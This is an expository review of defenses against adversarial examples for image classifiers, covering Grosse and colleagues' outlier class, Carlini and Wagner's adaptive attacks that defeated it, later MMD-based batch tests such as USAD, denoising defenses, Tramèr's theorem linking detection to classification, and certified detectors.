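Suppose the defended network gives an altered image of a 0 a score of 9 for the outlier class, 6 for the target digit 7, and 4 for the digit 0. The C&W loss compares the target's score with the highest score among the other classes, which here is the outlier class's, so the attack changes the image to lower the outlier score relative to the score for 7. When the attack succeeds, 7 scores higher than the outlier class and the other nine digits. The attacker doesn't have to modify the algorithm or even know which output is the outlier class.

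FGSM does not target a particular label, so it does not try to avoid the outlier class. The detection rates above 99% for FGSM are therefore weak evidence of how the network would handle an attack that targets a particular digit.

For JSMA, Grosse and colleagues always targeted the most likely wrong digit, never the outlier class. A JSMA example that lands in the outlier class has therefore missed its target. The 83.76% detection rate on MNIST largely measures how often JSMA failed within its limit of 80 pixels, and a better search could succeed on the same images.

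Carlini and Wagner had already described one way JSMA gets stuck. When it uses logits, it adds up the effects on all the other labels with equal weight. It will not change a pixel that raises the target's score by 10 if the same change raises the score of the least likely label by 15, even though the model has no chance of predicting that label.

Moving the detector into a separate network doesn't solve the problem. Gong and co-workers had done this, and Carlini and Wagner simply merged their classifier and detector into one function with an extra output:

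$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_i Z_F(x)_i$$

Here N is the number of ordinary labels, Z_F(x) is the vector of the classifier's logits, and Z_D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input. If the largest digit logit is 10, a detector score of 0.5 makes the extra output 15, the largest of all the outputs, while a score of −0.5 makes it only 5. The merged function behaves like a network with an outlier class, so the C&W attack works on it without further changes. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, with a mean distortion of 2.31. In their conference talk, Carlini and Wagner gave the general rule that an attacker should minimize over the full defense by adding the detector's loss to the classifier's.

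Dropout randomization, proposed by Feinman and co-workers, was harder to evade. It switches off random parts of the network and flags inputs for which the output varies too much. An informed attacker still evaded it 98% of the time on MNIST by optimizing over many random settings at once, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the mean distortion needed to evade detection by 95%, more than any other detector in the study.

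### Recommendations for testing a defense

Carlini and Wagner drew practical advice from these failures. Five of their recommendations concern the minimum that a proposal for a new defense should include:

1. Use a strong attack. FGSM and JSMA are reasonable as a first check, but if a defense stops them, the reason may be the weakness of the attack.
2. Show that white-box attacks fail. This means constructing a differentiable function that is lowest when an input both fools the classifier and passes the detector, then running a strong iterative attack on that function.
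3. Report true positive and false positive rates, preferably including the true positive rate at 1% false positives. A detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never flags clean inputs, and useless if it flags many of them.
4. Test on more than MNIST.
5. Release the source code.

The fourth recommendation is based largely on results for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which looks for unusual activity in an image's later principal components. On MNIST, it detected C&W examples when the attacker didn't know about it. But Carlini and Wagner found that the difference it detected came from the border of the image, where real digits almost never have ink and the attack had changed some pixels. The top two rows of real digits are blank 99.9% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. A detector can therefore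 look successful on MNIST because of how the dataset's creators centered the digits.

They also advised researchers to test whether high-confidence examples transfer to the defended model and to report the mean distortion of successful attacks. Success rates at a fixed distortion are hard to compare when papers choose different values.

The February experiments already met part of this standard. Grosse and colleagues had attacked the defended model directly, reported false positives, tried substitute models and used two datasets besides MNIST. Their serious omission was that they didn't test against a strong attack. Their code was also unavailable, so others had to rebuild the outlier class before they could test it. Carlini and Wagner published their attack code on a page called *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*.

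### The October revision

Grosse and colleagues revised their paper in October 2017. In February, they had described the work in the abstract as a step towards "a model-agnostic defense against adversarial examples", but they now described it as a step towards understanding adversarial examples. They had also called it a countermeasure in the February introduction. In the revised text, they said that they meant the statistical test as a tool for investigating the distribution of adversarial examples, not as a defense. They conceded in a footnote that the test had the vulnerability Carlini and Wagner had found, and added that such attacks need more computation.

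These changes narrow the claims for the statistical test more than those for the outlier class. The revision includes no experiments with the C&W attack, and Grosse and co-authors still conclude that the outlier class results in robustness to adversaries. They also describe it as robust to "adaptive" attackers, but these attackers switch to another existing algorithm or use a substitute model, and none runs an attack designed to get past the outlier class.

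The comparison with other work has a similar weakness. Grosse and colleagues criticize the detector of Metzen and co-workers as limited when the adversary adapts. In the May study, that detector increased the distortion of informed attacks on CIFAR-10 by 34%, while Grosse and colleagues' own outlier class increased it by 8%. In the revision, they also expect defensive distillation to combine well with both of their methods, because it increases the distortion an attacker needs. For the C&W attack on MNIST, distillation increased the mean distortion from 1.76 to 2.2, but the attack still succeeded every time.

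The footnote is right that the C&W attack needs more computation. Carlini and Wagner described its L2 version as 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 attacks. But none of their attacks took longer than a few minutes on any input, and the L2 version can process hundreds of inputs in parallel. The search can also be cut from 10,000 gradient steps to 1,000, which usually gave a result within 5% of the longer search's. Their version for changing as few pixels as possible was significantly faster than JSMA as originally implemented in cleverhans, the library that Grosse and colleagues had used.

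A few minutes per input would matter to someone who needed many adversarial examples, and that may well be the defender. Training an outlier class on C&W examples requires one for every training image, while a malware writer may need only one that works. The attacker would also need most of that computation to run the C&W attack on an undefended network, so the outlier class is not the reason for most of it.

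## 2018 to 2026: later work on the test and the extra class

### Three changes to the batch test

In 2021, Gao and colleagues repeated the failed CIFAR-10 experiment with six attacks, including FGSM and the C&W attack, and the test missed the adversarial examples again. They attributed the failure to three problems that their new test addresses: the Gaussian kernel compared raw pixels, nobody had tuned its bandwidth, and adversarial inputs may not be independent of one another.

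The new kernel mainly compares the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer, which Gao and colleagues call semantic features. The classifier computes its label from these numbers, so an attack that changes the label has to change them too, however little it changes the pixels. The kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon_0)\, s(x,y) + \epsilon_0\big]\, q(x,y)$$

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. The pixel part is there for a theoretical reason. Suppose an attack gave every 0 the features of a 7 and every 7 the features of a 0. The features as a whole might then have the same distribution as before, and a kernel on features alone would miss the attack. With q and ε₀ included, the MMD is zero only if the images themselves have the same distribution.

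The new test needs a classifier, unlike the February test, but not necessarily the one under attack. It also detected attacks on a ResNet-34 using features from a ResNet-18, and vice versa. Gao and colleagues attributed this to the transfer of adversarial examples between models.

To set ε₀ and the two bandwidths, they maximize an estimate of test power. For n inputs per set, the power is roughly

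$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\,J - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the rejection threshold, and σ measures how much the estimated MMD varies from sample to sample. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the power depends mostly on √n × J, and doubling J is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of inputs. The defender doesn't know the attack in advance, so the procedure maximizes J on one part of the suspect data and runs the test on the rest. This uses a lot of data. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues trained the kernel on 500 suspect images and then tested separate sets of 500.

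The third change accounts for dependence between inputs. If an attacker makes four adversarial versions of each photograph, each set contains near-copies. Shuffling scatters them across both sets, so a permutation test can give a significant result even when the two sets came from the same source. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which leaves both sets intact and multiplies each pair's term in the MMD by random weights. The weights are correlated for neighboring inputs, to reflect the dependence in the data.

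Dependence can't explain the 2017 failure, because it makes a test reject too often, and the old test rejected too rarely. Gao and colleagues blame only the kernel and the bandwidth for the missed attacks. The correction also seems to have been very mild, since the correlation between neighboring weights at the setting they chose is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

### Attacks on the improved test

Gao and colleagues argue that their test is hard to attack because it trains a new kernel on each suspect dataset, so an attacker can't know the parameters beforehand. For their adaptive attack, they used a version of the test with fixed parameters and tried to lower J directly, both with and without trying to mislead the classifier as well. The test still detected the resulting examples.

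Examples made only to lower J, however, fooled the classifier 89.08% of the time, while those made both to lower J and to mislead the classifier fooled it only 61.34% of the time. This is odd, because adding the second goal should have raised the rate. Gao and colleagues read the drop as a sign that evading the test weakens the attack, but the optimization could equally have worked badly, in which case withstanding the attack is weak evidence that the test is robust.

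Others soon designed attacks for this purpose. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) found in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* that an attacker can evade a range of detectors by optimizing adversarial examples to match the distribution of clean inputs in every layer of a network at once. If this succeeds, a freshly trained kernel is unlikely to help much, because the features it compares no longer differ.

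In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked two-sample tests in general by minimizing several test statistics jointly. As a defense, they proposed training the kernel on the pairs of datasets that such an attack produces.

### Denoising suspicious batches

Discarding a flagged batch also discards any clean inputs in it. *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) denoises flagged batches instead. It uses an MMD with a trained kernel to compare each batch with a clean reference set. Batches close enough to the reference set go straight to the classifier. The others first pass through a denoiser, a network trained to make adversarial images resemble clean ones, as measured by the same MMD, and to help the classifier label them correctly.

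They motivate the design with a bound on the classifier's error rate:

$$\text{error on adversarial data} \le \text{error on clean data} + d_1$$

Here d₁ is the L1 divergence, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean and adversarial distributions assign to the same set of inputs. If a classifier misclassifies 5% of clean images and 95% of adversarial ones, d₁ must be at least 0.9. An attacker who makes the two distributions nearly identical therefore can't raise the error rate much. The bound makes the earlier argument from error rates precise.

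The bound does not cover the detector, though. Zhang and colleagues use the MMD because d₁ is hard to estimate from samples, but a small MMD estimate doesn't guarantee a small d₁. An attack could therefore still evade the detector and do a lot of damage.

In the published version, Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier leading defenses on both clean images and images altered by adaptive white-box attacks, for CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet-1K. An earlier version of the paper, *DDAD* (2025), reports 94.16% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 67.53% under attack at an L-infinity distortion of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in that comparison reached 63.38% under attack.

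Those results use batches of 100, and accuracy became unstable with smaller ones. When a mixed batch was mostly clean, the detector often passed all of it, so the few adversarial images reached the classifier without denoising. Accuracy on mixed batches fell from over 90% to about 80% as the share of adversarial images rose to 30%.

### Measuring spread and instability

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that the MMD is the wrong statistic for small batches. It mainly detects a shift in the features' average position, while attacks also change how widely the features spread and how strongly noise affects them. USAD measures these two properties separately.

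It measures a set's spread as one minus the average similarity between different members, using a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features. The statistic is the squared difference between the two sets' spreads. The sets {0, 3} and {1, 2} from the earlier worked example have the same mean, but with σ = 1 their spreads are 1 − 0.011 = 0.989 and 1 − 0.607 = 0.393, so the statistic is about 0.35.

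To measure instability, USAD adds random noise to each image 200 times and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features. It still uses an MMD, here to compare the matrices of the suspect batch with those of clean images. Adversarial examples often lie just past a decision boundary, where a little noise can change the features a great deal. Examples pushed further past the boundary, as κ allows in the C&W attack, should be harder to detect this way. In the experiments, FGSM examples lay closest to the boundary, and the instability measure detected them most often.

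USAD combines the two measures, weighting them by how they vary together on clean data, and sets its threshold with an ordinary permutation test at the 0.05 level. The table shows test power on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distortion of 4/255. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps within the allowed distortion. MMD-DUAL is a newer MMD test that combines several learned kernels.

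| Test | 10 inputs, all adversarial | 10 inputs, adaptive attack | 50 inputs, 80% clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.292 | – | 0.052 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | – | 0.068 |
| Instability only | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.066 |
| Spread only | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.778 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.350 |

With ten inputs, the improvement over the 2021 test is large, but MMD-DUAL accounts for more than half of it. The adaptive attack is designed to mislead the classifier and lower the test's statistic at the same time. It made the spread measure almost ineffective, but the combined test still had a power of 0.818, which rose to 0.998 with 20 inputs.

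An adaptive version of the C&W attack was more effective. It used the detector's parameters and 200 optimization steps per image, and its examples had a mean L2 distortion of only 0.072. USAD flagged 44.8% of 50-image batches made up entirely of these examples. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success because a recent detector that judges images one at a time caught none of them. The detection rate is well above the 5% expected by chance, but the attack was much shorter than the original C&W attack.

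Feng Liu co-authored the 2021 test, the denoising defense, USAD and the work by Xu and colleagues. Much of the favorable evidence therefore comes from overlapping groups of researchers who designed both the defenses and the adaptive attacks on them.

### Diluted batches and harmless changes

An attacker can still easily weaken a batch test by mixing in clean inputs. When ten of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, USAD's power was 0.350, while the spread measure alone reached 0.778. The instability measure makes USAD harder to attack directly, but it mostly adds noise in a mixed batch like this one.

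Zhou and colleagues derive a rule like the earlier one for the MMD, in which halving the adversarial share requires about four times as much data. The amount of data is measured by the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), for n clean reference images and m suspect ones. With 100 reference images, it is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it cannot exceed 100. A larger batch therefore has a limited benefit unless the defender also collects more clean images.

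The experiments fit this. At a distortion of 8/255 with 10% of the images adversarial, USAD's power rose from 0.650 for batches of 50 to 0.961 for batches of 1,000. With 5% adversarial, its power was only 0.396 even for batches of 1,000. By the fourfold rule, reaching 0.650 with 5% adversarial would take an effective sample size of about 133, which isn't possible with 100 reference images. With 1% adversarial, the test flagged 6.7% of batches of 1,000, barely more than its false positive rate.

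Harmless changes in the data can also set off these tests, as the blurred digits of 2017 suggested. Zhou and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The spread measure flagged 9.75% of its batches and the instability measure 7.77%, instead of the intended 5%. When they raised the thresholds until the measures flagged only 1% of these batches, both still detected over 99% of PGD batches. But setting the thresholds this way requires a sample of the harmless change in advance, and CIFAR-10.1 was built to resemble the original data.

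### Tramèr's theorem

The outlier class is meant to detect adversarial examples one input at a time. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector of this kind can build a robust classifier from it, though the classifier is very slow and withstands only half as much distortion as the detector.

A detector here means a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. The new classifier receives an image x′, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2, and does the following:

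1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another image first, that image is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is at most ε from x. The detector gives the correct label to every image it accepts in that range, so the classifier's output is correct.

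Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. MNIST illustrates why the factor is two. Its pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so an attacker allowed an L-infinity distortion of 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey square, and no classifier can then recover the original label. A detector can reject the square, so in principle it can be robust at almost twice the distance.

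The classifier is slow because nobody knows an efficient way to search all the images around x′ when the detector is a neural network. That makes it useless in practice, but Tramèr uses it to check whether published results are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and data seem to limit robust classifiers more than computing time does. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but accuracy is lower on new ones. So if a detector's results imply a slow classifier far better than any known one, either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification or the results are too optimistic. Nobody has proved that extra computing time can't help, so the check gives reason to doubt the results but doesn't disprove them.

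Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied that classifiers could be built that were more robust than the best available. The largest gaps were hard to believe. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and co-workers implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance where the best existing classifier had 30%.

### What the theorem implies for the outlier class

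The outlier class of Grosse and colleagues is one of the 12. From their MNIST results, Tramèr calculated a robust accuracy of at least 98% at an L-infinity distance of 0.5. By the theorem, a slow classifier would then exist with a robust accuracy of at least 98% at a distance of 0.25. The best classifier Tramèr measured at that distance had 94%.

Grosse and colleagues never made that claim. The 98% figure is valid only if the attacks they ran were as strong as any attack within that distance, and Tramèr says in a footnote that the calculation treats results on fixed attacks as an approximation of the worst case. That approximation is poor for the outlier class. In February the class had caught every FGSM example with ε = 0.5, so the 98% probably reflects little more than the network's accuracy on clean digits. In May the C&W attack succeeded completely against the class, which fits the second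 explanation, that the results were too optimistic.

Testing a detector against adaptive attacks doesn't guarantee a believable result either. Raghuram and co-workers (2021) tested an MNIST detector against adaptive attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 8.9 and reported that it missed at most 5% of them, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. Tramèr points out that 8.9 is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different class, so an attacker could replace the image with a clean image of another digit.

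None of this applies to the batch tests, because the theorem requires a decision about each input. Zhou and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to test batches. Their statistics can be split into one contribution per input, so a defender can rank the images in a flagged batch by how much each contributed to the alarm. But the guarantee on false positives holds only for the batch as a whole.

### Certified detectors

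A certified defense comes with a proof for individual images that no change up to a given size can produce a wrong label. For a detector, the proof must show that every image altered within that limit either keeps its correct label or gets rejected. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so unlike the results of February 2017, it can't fall when someone invents a better attack.

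Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) built a certified network with a rejection option, which is a version of the outlier class with provable robustness. Tramèr reports that its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 37% at an L-infinity distance of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

Tramèr compares the 2021 detector with a certified classifier from 2020 by Huan Zhang and co-workers, which has no rejection option and reached a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The theorem also works in reverse: a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε, which rejects any input that has a differently labeled image within ε/2. Applying this to the 2020 classifier gives 39% at 8/255 and 33% at 16/255, almost exactly what the 2021 detector achieved, though the 2021 detector is efficient. At 8/255, the network with a rejection option had 37% certified accuracy and the one without had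 33%, so the option added about four percentage points.
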